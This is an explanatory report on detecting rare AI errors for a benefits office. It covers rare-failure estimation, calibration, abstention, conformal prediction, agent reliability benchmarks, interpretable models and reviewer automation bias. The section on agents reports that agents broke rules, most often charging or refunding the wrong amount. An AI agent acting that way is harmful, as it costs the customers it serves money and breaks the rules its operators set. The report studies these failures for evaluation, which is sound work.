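A supplier can sometimes use an earlier version of its own model to estimate how often rare failures occur. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studies failures that further training has made rare, such as writing code that leaks a password through its running time. The method compares the models before and after that training, then shifts the output probabilities back past those of the original model until failures are common enough to count. It uses one batch of these outputs to estimate the failure rate and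 how fast that rate changes with the size of the shift, then extrapolates to the failure rate of the further-trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. This is much more accurate than most forecasts in this area, but it covers only failures on prompts the tester has already chosen.

### Failures missing from the sample

Suppose 20 of the 36 failures on typed letters each year come from one landlord's letters. His letterhead has an account number right beside the rent, and the software misreads every letter he sends. These letters make up 1 in 10,000 claims, and nobody at the office knows about the problem. Would any of these methods detect it?

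A random sample of 10,000 letters has a 37 percent chance of missing this landlord. The best split between handwritten and typed letters raises that chance to 43 percent because it checks fewer typed ones. If the office used 90 percent of its checks on handwritten letters, the chance would be 90 percent. Targeted testing measures the known problem more precisely but makes new ones harder to discover.

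It can also make the office overconfident. There is a 22 percent chance that the clerk finds no failures among the 8,295 typed letters. The usual formula would then put the failure rate for typed letters at zero and the overall rate at about 0.082 percent, with an interval from 0.069 to 0.095 percent. That interval doesn't include the true rate of 0.1 percent.

The cross-entropy method is more exposed to this, because it moves tests away from anything that hasn't failed yet. Defensive sampling limits how much one failure can count. If 10 percent of the tests come from the original distribution, no failure can have a weight above ten. But in a test of 10,000, a single failure with that weight would still add 0.1 percentage points and double the estimate. If no round finds a failure, the method is the same as random sampling. This happened to Kim and colleagues in ten of their 27 combinations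 of model and problem, where 8 votes produced no failures on any of the roughly 100,000 versions. For these they give an upper limit of 0.00053 percent, based on a million draws. But those draws reuse stored answers to the same 100,000 versions, so they are weaker evidence than a million fresh tests.

Subset simulation would probably miss the landlord as well. It finds severe failures by working up from mild ones, but letters that look almost like his cause no trouble, so no milder failures lead to his. Extreme value forecasts have a similar weakness. A test of 1,000 cases has a 90 percent chance of containing none of his letters, and the line through the ten worst other cases gives no information about a kind of case that always fails. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their test set may be too small to capture the extremes.

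When importance sampling depends on a search, it can fail more obviously, by returning an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that this often happened for the rarest outputs in Wu and Hilton's setting. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function used in cryptography. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

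Extrapolation from internal numbers can give a sensible estimate for a failure nobody has seen, if its assumptions hold. Parulekar and Liu found that treating the components as independent tends to make the estimates too high. Their alternative, a staged method similar to subset simulation, was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted as much worse, the older method often did better because it tended to overestimate. Someone still has to specify which output to look for, so the office can't estimate the probability of a letterhead problem it hasn't thought of.

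A known failure can also take an unfamiliar form. Reichherzer and colleagues found that reweighting worked best for short pieces of code that could fail in only one way. For longer functions, the amplified model didn't always reproduce all the ways the real one failed, and the reweighted estimates were sometimes far off. Extrapolating the trend avoided those large errors.

The office should therefore keep a good share of its checks for claims drawn at random, from as close to real use as possible, and report those results separately. If the clerk finds 140 failures among the 1,705 handwritten letters and none among the 8,295 typed ones, the failure rate for typed letters could still be as high as 0.036 percent by the rule of three. Adding this to the upper end of the interval for handwriting gives a cautious upper limit of 0.13 percent, or about 260 failures a year.

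## Whether the system can flag its own likely errors

Random checks find unknown errors slowly. The office could find them faster if the model's output showed which claims it is likely to get wrong. Most models calculate a score before giving an answer, and a supplier can turn that score into a confidence level, an estimate of the probability that the answer is right. If confidence is low on most of the errors, the office can pick out doubtful claims without understanding the model or knowing what those claims have in common.

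A system's ability to flag its own likely errors depends on calibration and discrimination, which people easily confuse. Calibration is how closely the system's stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

If the fraud model reports 97 percent confidence on every claim and is right about 97 percent of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but the office can't use its confidence scores to tell which claims it got wrong. Another equally accurate model might report 52 percent on every claim it gets right and 51 percent on every claim it gets wrong. Its confidence is far too low, but the office could find all 300 errors by checking the claims marked 51 percent.

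### Measuring calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the cases by confidence into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = Σ (share of cases in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Testers measure discrimination with the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which shows the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers with confidence above each possible threshold. The area under this curve (AUROC) is the same measure as the AUC in the X-ray studies, applied to confidence. It is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting a tie as half. At 0.5, confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and at 1 it separates them perfectly.

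Three models, each wrong on 300 of 10,000 claims, show how far the two measures can diverge:

| Confidence the model reports | ECE with ten bins | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on every claim | 0 | 0.5 |
| 52% when right, 51% when wrong | 0.45 | 1 |
| 94% on 5,000 claims it always gets right, 100% on the 5,000 that include all its errors | 0 | 0.24 |

The last model is the worst of the three, because all its errors are among the claims it is most confident about. It still gets a perfect ECE, since every claim falls in the top bin (90 to 100 percent), where accuracy and average confidence are both 97 percent. A well-calibrated model this accurate will have most of its cases in that bin, so the office should ask for narrower bins there.

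Real systems can also do well on one measure, discrimination or calibration, and badly on the other. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) compared ways of getting confidence scores from models that answer questions about medical images. One method was among the best at separating right answers from wrong ones on 11 of 12 models, but among the worst calibrated on several. The paper recommends choosing a method for its discrimination if the system will hand over doubtful cases, and for its calibration if clinicians will see the confidence score.

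### Passing the least certain claims to a caseworker

Handing over doubtful cases is called abstention. Suppose the 1,000 test claims with the lowest confidence contain 180 of the 300 errors. If caseworkers take those claims, the model decides the other 9,000 and gets 120 wrong, so its error rate falls from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Over a year, caseworkers would receive 20,000 claims, and the model's wrong decisions would fall from 6,000 to 2,400. The total number of wrong decisions also depends on how well the caseworkers decide their claims.

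The office could hand over more claims or fewer. Researchers plot the remaining error rate against the share of cases the system decides, and call the result a risk-coverage curve. Here are some points on it:

| Share of claims the model decides | Error rate if confidence is uninformative | Error rate in the example | Error rate if all errors have the lowest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
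| 99% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| 97% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 90% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| 70% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 0% |

The example model has an AUROC of about 0.81. With a model like this, abstaining on more claims soon catches few additional errors. The first 1,000 claims that caseworkers take contain 180 errors, but the last 2,000 in the table contain only 25, so caseworkers would have to decide 80 of those claims for each error they intercept. As with discovered groups, the office should choose its cut-off on one set of claims and measure the error rate on another.

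A supplier may offer to recalibrate the model, which usually means rescaling its confidence scores to match the measured accuracy, for instance by turning every 99 into a 95. But *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) shows that such rescaling does little for abstention, because it rarely changes the order of the cases. The 1,000 least certain claims would still be the same 1,000. To do better, the supplier needs a score that reorders the claims, for example one that takes account of each claim's features.

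Pan and colleagues argue that testers should count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and refers the case to a person. That seems right, as long as the supplier also reports how many cases the system decided itself. Otherwise a system that referred every claim to a person would look perfect.

### Errors made with high confidence

The model made the remaining 120 errors with higher confidence, so under this scheme no caseworker will look at them. They may also be concentrated in one group. The earlier model made 150 errors on the 500 irregular earners and 150 on everyone else. Suppose its 1,000 lowest-confidence claims include all 150 errors on regular earners but only 50 claims from irregular earners, 30 of them errors. The error rate on the claims it still decides is again 1.3 percent overall, and zero for regular earners. But for irregular earners,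 who needed abstention most, the rate has only fallen from 30 percent to 27 percent (120 of 450).

If the model has learned caseworkers' mistakes about irregular income, it may wrongly flag claims that involve such income with high confidence. Its confidence also doesn't reflect errors made before it receives the data. If the scanning software records a rent of $650 as $65,000, the fraud model may be very confident in a judgment based on the wrong rent.

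*Performance of the Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4o, tested on the Chinese nursing exam, gave a confidence score of 8 or more to 232 of its 237 answers, including 67 of its 71 wrong ones. Handing the other five to a person would have lowered its error rate only from 30.0 to 28.9 percent. Newer models can do much better, but they vary a lot.

*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 decision models on 1,273 exam questions. A decision model chooses from a fixed list of options and returns a probability for each. The paper examined what would happen if a user accepted only answers with a probability of at least 90 percent.

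JEV, a decision model from the company TypeSafe, answered 88.3 percent of all the questions correctly. It gave 69 percent of its answers a probability above the cut-off, and only 1.7 percent of those were wrong. For Solar Decide Flash, 12.8 percent of the answers above the same cut-off were wrong. Kev 4B was the least accurate model overall, at 67.7 percent, but of the 16 percent of its answers that reached the cut-off, only 3.0 percent were wrong. A buyer therefore can't assume that "90 percent confident" means the same thing from two suppliers, or that the more accurate model makes fewer confident errors.

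The probabilities can also change when a user asks the same question again. In three runs, JEV chose the same answer to 98 percent of the questions, but the probability it assigned to that answer changed on more than half of them. The average change was only about 1.5 percentage points, but Freyer and colleagues point out that an answer at 89 percent in one run and 91 percent in the next would go to a person the first time and skip review the second. Four of the other models returned identical answers and probabilities every time.

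These were public exam questions, which the models may have seen in training, and each came with four possible answers, unlike a real patient's case. Confidence may also distinguish right answers from wrong ones less well on some sets of questions than on others. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports that JEV's confidence had an AUROC of 0.84 on one medical benchmark but 0.65 on another. On all three benchmarks where the researchers assessed calibration, JEV's average probability exceeded its accuracy by 5.8 to 13.6 percentage points.

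Calibration can vary between subjects too. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six language models 100 questions in each of 20 medical specialties. The average ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. Some of this error comes from the small samples. A perfectly calibrated model that reported 90 percent confidence on all 100 questions would typically show an ECE of about 0.024 by chance, but chance seems unlikely to explain 0.141. Accuracy was also a poor guide to calibration. Gemini 2.5 was more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (90.4 and 88.6 percent), but its ECE was about 50 percent higher.

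Irrelevant details can affect a model's confidence. *Calibrated?* (2026) added patients' sexual orientation or religion to medical questions whose answers did not depend on them. This lowered OpenBioLLM-70B's AUROC by up to 0.037 but raised GPT-5.1's.

### Ranges with a guarantee

Stated confidence comes with no guarantee. Conformal prediction adds one, and it works with any model, including an opaque one. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a common version called split conformal prediction. Suppose the office has a model that estimates each claimant's yearly income, and wants to put a range around the estimate that contains the true income 97 percent of the time. It would proceed as follows:

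1. Divide the claims with known incomes into two parts.
2. Train the model on one part.
3. Run the model on the other part, say 999 claims, and record how far each estimate is from the true income.
4. Rank these errors from smallest to largest. Multiply the coverage wanted by the number of claims plus one, and round up. Here that gives 0.97 × 1,000 = 970, so take the 970th smallest error, which might be $1,800.
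5. For each new claim, report the model's estimate plus or minus $1,800.

If the new claim comes from the same source as the 999, its error is equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,000 errors, so the chance that it is among the 970 smallest is 97 percent. This doesn't depend on how the model works or how accurate it is, although an inaccurate model will produce very wide ranges.

For yes-or-no decisions, a similar procedure returns "fraudulent", "honest" or both, and the office can send a claim to a caseworker when it returns both.

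The guarantee is again an average over cases. Irregular earners file 5 percent of the claims, so the ranges could be right for every regular earner but only 40 percent of irregular earners and still be right 97 percent of the time overall. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95 percent of patients but never for anyone under 25.

### Why nobody can guarantee 97 percent for each person

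A claimant would prefer a range with a 97 percent chance of being right for people exactly like her. Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can guarantee this for everyone without further assumptions about the data. A method that did so for every possible population would have to give ranges of infinite average length to almost everybody, except people whose exact combination of features is common enough to recur. If nobody with her exact income and circumstances appears in the data, the office can't rule out that people like her have completely different outcomes.

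Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker promise was possible, covering every group above a certain size instead of every individual. A crude way to keep that promise is to make errors so rare overall that no group can have too many. To protect every group that makes up at least 5 percent of claimants, the office would allow errors on 3 percent of 5 percent, or 0.15 percent of all claims. Even if all those errors fell on one such group, its ranges would still be right 97 percent of the time.

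This makes the ranges much wider. Overall coverage would have to be 99.85 percent, and 0.9985 × 1,000 rounds up to 999, so the office would have to use the largest of its 999 errors. To protect groups as small as 1 percent, it would need the 1,000th smallest of 999 errors, which doesn't exist. The range would have no limits until the office had collected at least 3,333 claims. Barber and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, no method can do essentially better than this crude one.

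Their result is less discouraging if the office defines its groups in advance. It can run the five steps separately for irregular earners, for example, and get a 97 percent guarantee for them as a group. This takes at least 33 claims from the group. With only 33, the range is as wide as the largest error, and narrowing it takes many more claims. With enough data, the office could also give individual ranges by assuming that people with similar circumstances have similar outcomes, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption being right.

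### Confidence and consistency in AI agents

AI agents add a further difficulty because, unlike the fraud model, they may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Rabanser and colleagues studied this together with confidence in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which came out between March 2024 and May 2026. They used twelve measures of reliability, in four categories:

| Category | What the researchers measured |
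|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, the same kinds of action, the same order of actions, and similar costs |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change, or users reword their instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which is based on the average squared gap between confidence and result |
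| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

The researchers tested the agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's tasks involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning through several steps, and the researchers used the 165 tasks in its validation set. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used its 26 airline tasks without known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times, with random variation in its wording turned off where the supplier allowed it, and rated its confidence from 0 to 100 at the end. The researchers also repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, altered data formats and deliberate tool failures.

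To measure whether an agent gets the same result each time, they calculated (2 × success rate − 1)² for each task and averaged the scores. An agent that succeeds or fails on all five runs of a task scores 1, and one that succeeds on three of the five scores 0.04. Two agents can both be 60 percent accurate if one always solves the same 60 percent of tasks and the other solves every task three times out of five. A buyer could find out which tasks the first agent can't do and avoid giving it those, but the second agent could fail on any task.

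Consistency across repeated attempts was low for all the models. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and the newest models were not reliably better across both benchmarks. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each attempt, but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, perhaps because larger models can use more approaches to a task.

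Recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, were noticeably better at estimating how often they succeed (calibration). Their ability to recognise which tasks they had failed (discrimination) generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

The improvement on τ-bench should not reassure a buyer much. For most models, handing over the least confident τ-bench tasks worked no better than handing over random ones, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. These results are also rough, because they come from just 26 tasks. On GAIA, most models could pick out their failures at least modestly well, though this ability had not improved over time.

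Most agents coped well with tool failures and changed data formats, but some still failed when an instruction was reworded. The newest models broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is worrying for anyone who handles benefits. Overall, reliability improved only slightly over two years, while accuracy rose steadily.

Rabanser and colleagues list several limitations. They used two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and ran each with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Another scaffold might give different results. A language model judged the safety violations, and it can make mistakes. The choice of measures, and of how to combine them, is partly subjective. Turning off random variation may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in use. The researchers measured confidence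 only by the agents' own ratings, because buyers usually can't see a commercial model's internal probabilities. Other measures might better distinguish the agents' successes from their failures.

An office that used an agent to investigate claims could run it several times on each claim and refer the claim to a caseworker if the answers differed. That would catch many unstable answers, but not an error the agent repeats every time, like the arithmetic mistake one language model kept making with the fraction 2/7.

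## Whether explanations and interpretable models reveal errors

If a model makes the same error every time and with high confidence, neither its confidence scores nor repeated runs will expose the error. Someone who could read how the model reaches its answers might still notice it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case, from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die.

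### Asthma and the pneumonia models

The researchers wanted to admit high-risk pneumonia patients to hospital and treat low-risk ones at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models they tried. On one set of patients, the networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted features. They also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

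In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. But a doctor who followed the rule that asthma lowers risk would have sent home some of the patients in most danger.

An accuracy test couldn't expose the problem, because the test patients had received the same care. Suppose that 5 percent of asthma patients die after intensive care and 25 percent would die at home. A model that predicts 5 percent matches the death rate in the test records, so it scores better than one that predicts 25 percent, which is the risk the doctor needs to know.

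The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned that asthma lowers the risk. They knew several ways to remove this pattern, but they worried about similar ones that nobody had found. If pregnant women, like asthma patients, received more aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern about asthma but could be corrected by changing one weight.

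Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used data on 14,199 pneumonia patients from the project to train a model that was meant to be both accurate and readable. It calculates a risk score as a sum:

score = baseline + Σ *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

The first sum has a term for each of 46 features, such as age or temperature, and a doctor can view each term as a graph. The second sum has ten terms, each for a pair of features. The score is the logarithm of the odds of death, so one extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7 and raises a 10 percent risk to about 23 percent. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point.

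The graphs showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier and more aggressive treatment. If they are right, they can delete those terms or redraw the graphs. The model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this data, so the readable model nearly matched them.

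A stress test like the one for phone types could probably have found the asthma pattern without a readable model. Testers would change "asthma" from no to yes and see the predicted risk fall. Doing this for all 46 features would take an afternoon, but a neural network can also combine features, and there are 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three to try. The readable model's predictions depend only on its 56 terms, so a doctor who has looked at all 56 graphs has seen the whole model and has an assurance that no amount of testing can give.

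The doctor also has to recognise that a pattern is wrong. This was easy with asthma, but the graph for age was harder to judge. The risk jumps at 67 and again at 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether retirement, doctors' attitudes or chance was responsible. A caseworker who saw that irregular income raises the fraud score might agree, especially if the model had learned this from caseworkers' mistakes. Large models are also hard to check. The same researchers built one for hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms, which nobody is likely to read through.

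Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says that the unrepaired model is correct for a health insurer that wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care. It is wrong when a hospital uses it to change that care. According to Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, the readable rules were the key to discovering this problem, though someone could also have spotted it without reading any model, by asking what the records measured.

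### Whether readable models cost accuracy

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate than opaque ones, a belief that would lead many people to choose an opaque model. Her claim applies at least to data made up of meaningful fields. For example, three rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, the commercial tool used in American courts. In a contest based on about 10,000 loan applicants, Rudin's interpretable model was right 73.8 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the best opaque model (Rudin, *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*).

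Readability can even improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of method changed performance by at most 1 percent. Her team improved performance more by reading the results, finding problems in the data and correcting them.

Benefit claims also consist of meaningful fields, so the office should ask its supplier how well the best readable model did on the same test. The argument is weaker for scanned letters. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains on images, though she says developers can build some readability into such models without losing accuracy.

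Rudin's credit model is wrong about 26 percent of applicants, and reading it won't show which ones. Two people with identical credit records may behave differently, so some errors would remain even if every term in the model were sensible. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that even one false positive or false negative could be too many in high-stakes decisions, but a readable model would fail that standard too.

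A short model does make it easier to check one person's data. Staff enter 137 factors by hand to calculate a COMPAS score. If they mistype 1 percent of the entries, three quarters of the forms will contain a mistake. Rudin's slides mention Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated score. At the same error rate, a third of claims would contain a mistake in the fraud model's 40 fields. A model with three short rules leaves much less to mistype.

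The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that accuracy should come first. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) recounts his point that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that nobody is sure how lithium stabilises mood. Patients care more about whether a treatment works than how it works. London says that if simpler models are less accurate, a blanket preference for them is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless they bring other benefits that make up for the lost accuracy.

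Suppose the office could replace its opaque model, which is 97 percent accurate, with a readable one that is 96.5 percent accurate. The readable model would make 1,000 more wrong decisions a year, so reading it would have to prevent more than 1,000 to reduce the total. That is possible, since giving irregular earners' claims to caseworkers prevented about 2,500 in the earlier example. But the office found that group by sorting the test errors, which works just as well with an opaque model. The readable model is worth its extra errors only if it exposes faults that sorting the errors would miss.

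London's comparison with drugs has a weakness. Doctors test a drug by giving it to some patients and counting how many recover, whereas an accuracy test compares a model's outputs with old records. The pneumonia networks did well on old records, but if doctors had followed their advice in a trial, asthma patients might have died at home. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue that better accuracy doesn't automatically mean better health, and in 2022 they wrote that evidence was lacking that even the most accurate medical systems had helped patients. They also argue that doctors may refuse to use systems they can't understand. That is a good reason to build readable models, but it doesn't show that readable models help people find errors.

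### How software explains one decision

The supplier of an opaque model may offer to explain each output afterwards. One common method is feature attribution, which divides the credit for an output among the features of the case. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes several versions, including SHAP, which calculates how much each feature contributed to the difference between the case's score and the average score.

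Suppose the fraud model gives a seasonal worker with a prepaid phone a score of 0.70, and the average score is 0.04. To find out what each feature contributed, the software recalculates the score with some features left out, by filling them in with values from other claims and averaging the results. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that only two features matter:

| Features included | Fraud score |
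|---|---|
| Neither | 0.04 |
| Irregular income | 0.30 |
| Prepaid phone | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.70 |

If the software adds income first, income contributes 0.26 and the phone 0.40. If it adds the phone first, the phone contributes 0.06 and income 0.60. SHAP averages over all possible orders, which gives 0.43 for income and 0.23 for the phone, adding up to the full difference of 0.66. With 40 features there are over a trillion combinations, so the software usually has to estimate the averages from a sample.

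Another method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the claim, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. For images, a saliency map highlights the areas that most influenced the output.

### Why a wrong decision can have a plausible explanation

Suppose the seasonal worker is honest. The explanation is still arithmetically correct, but a fraudster with the same answers would get the same one. It shows the caseworker what raised the score, but not whether it should have. In the earlier breakdown by type of income, the model flagged 152 irregular earners, six of whom were fraudulent. If irregular income is the main reason for all 152 flags, the explanations can't help anyone pick out the six.

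An explanation is more useful if the caseworker can check the reason it gives. If the scanning software had recorded a rent of $650 as $65,000, the explanation would probably list the rent first, and anybody could see that the figure was absurd.

Saliency maps are often harder to check. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". She objects that researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, which makes both the map and the model look better than they are. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues in which explanation methods gave reassuring results even for untrained models. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist, complains in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* that people look at the pictures and pick the one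 that matches what they wanted to see.

Other explanations use a simpler model that usually gives the same output as the opaque one. Rudin points out that a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary, so the two must sometimes disagree. A copy that agrees with the fraud model on 90 percent of the 10,000 test claims disagrees on 1,000, and those could include all 300 of the fraud model's errors.

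A model built to copy an opaque one may use different features, even if the two almost always agree. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on features correlated with race, such as age and criminal history.

Shortcuts are harder to spot in an explanation, because the reader doesn't know what to look for. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring report that Adebayo and colleagues found in a 2022 test that explanations may fail to reveal when a model relies on a spurious correlation. In the seasonal worker's case, the prepaid phone's contribution of 0.23 looks wrong only to someone who knows that a charity has been giving such phones to honest people. Anyone else might think the phone a sensible clue. Someone who already suspected the phones could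 use a stress test instead of relying on the explanation.

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) concludes that current explanation methods can cause problems when doctors rely on them for decisions about individual patients. It recommends thorough validation instead, both on a developer's own data and on data from elsewhere, and advises against requiring explanations.

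Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring accept that explanations can't reliably reveal shortcuts, but defend explanations on other grounds. They cite a 2024 study in which radiologists searched chest X-rays for lung lesions with the help of an AI system. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with the opaque system alone. They were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, so the maps helped them catch individual errors. But Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring also cite experiments in which explanations made people accept automated outputs less critically, or made people and software perform worse together. They call for more research on when explanations help.

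Studying a model's internal numbers requires no approximation, but it doesn't reliably locate errors either. In the work on hidden stratification, clustering these numbers helped expose the chest-drain shortcut but failed on X-rays of bones and joints. The office could try this only if its supplier shared the model.

### What people do with a transparent model

If approximate explanations are the problem, a model simple enough to show in full should avoid it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this with four experiments on 3,800 people recruited online, registering their hypotheses in advance.

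Participants estimated the prices of New York City apartments with the help of a model. Some saw a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one that used eight. Half of each group could see how much the model added for each feature, and the rest saw only its prediction. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions almost always agreed, so any difference in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

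Both models added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. They therefore valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 above an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. The researchers put an apartment like this at the end to see who would notice that the price was far too high.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. On ordinary apartments, they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the opaque eight-feature model followed theirs (p = 0.5), though doing so would have made them more accurate. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see a model's workings stayed closer to its inflated price than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to match ordinary American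 housing, gave similar results.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people instead estimated all the prices before they learned that there was a model, then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. This time, people who saw the model's workings were no worse at correcting its mistakes than those who didn't.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that all the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd apartment. People who could work out the model's price in advance might also have become attached to it. The fourth experiment removed that possible attachment by no longer asking participants, 800 in all, to guess the model's prediction. Half of them also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

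Without the warning, people who saw the workings did worse again, on both the three-bathroom apartment and an even stranger one (p < 0.001 for each). When people were warned, the groups did not differ significantly, and people corrected the price more on average. This fits the idea that the numbers distracted people, though the experiment didn't measure attention directly.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested members of the public using a simple model in one market, and they say that specialists or other kinds of model might give different results. An estate agent would probably notice three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment whatever else was on the screen. The radiologists who benefited from saliency maps may have done so partly because they were experts, but the kind of explanation may have mattered too. A highlighted patch on an X-ray directs attention to the patient's lungs, whereas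 a list of prices per feature can draw attention away from the apartment.

The findings apply even less to developers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the strange apartments by reading the model. They could see that it put too much value on extra bathrooms, and they say this would have been harder with an opaque model. The same numbers distracted participants from the fault, but participants had to judge whatever apartment came next, while the researchers were looking for cases the model would get wrong and could invent any apartment. The pneumonia researchers were also searching for faults before anyone used the model on patients.

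Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's workings from decision-makers until they ask for them, and warning them when a case is unusual. A benefits office could follow this by having an analyst go through a readable model term by term before buying it. It could then show caseworkers the claim itself, with a warning if its combination of answers is rare.

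## Catching errors in use through reviewers, appeals and audits

The office could have a caseworker review each of the model's outputs before it takes effect. If the caseworker reviews 100 outputs a day, about three will be wrong, so a caseworker who approves all 100 without opening a file will still be right about 97 percent of the time.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In an artificial baggage-screening task that Wolfe and colleagues ran in 2005, people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Professionals have the same difficulty. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for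 baggage screeners. Part of the reason may be a response bias, described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, in which people who nearly always answer "nothing here" start to give that answer too quickly.

If the office's caseworkers missed 30 percent of the model's 6,000 errors a year, 1,800 would get through, and if they missed 7 percent, 420 would. Reading a claim is not much like scanning a suitcase, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

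Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. The only one that helped people find more of the rare targets was inserting short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also made them raise more false alarms.

Reviewers are also handicapped by already having the AI system's answer on the screen. This exposes them to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described this bias in aviation.

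*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of the size of this effect. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

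| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

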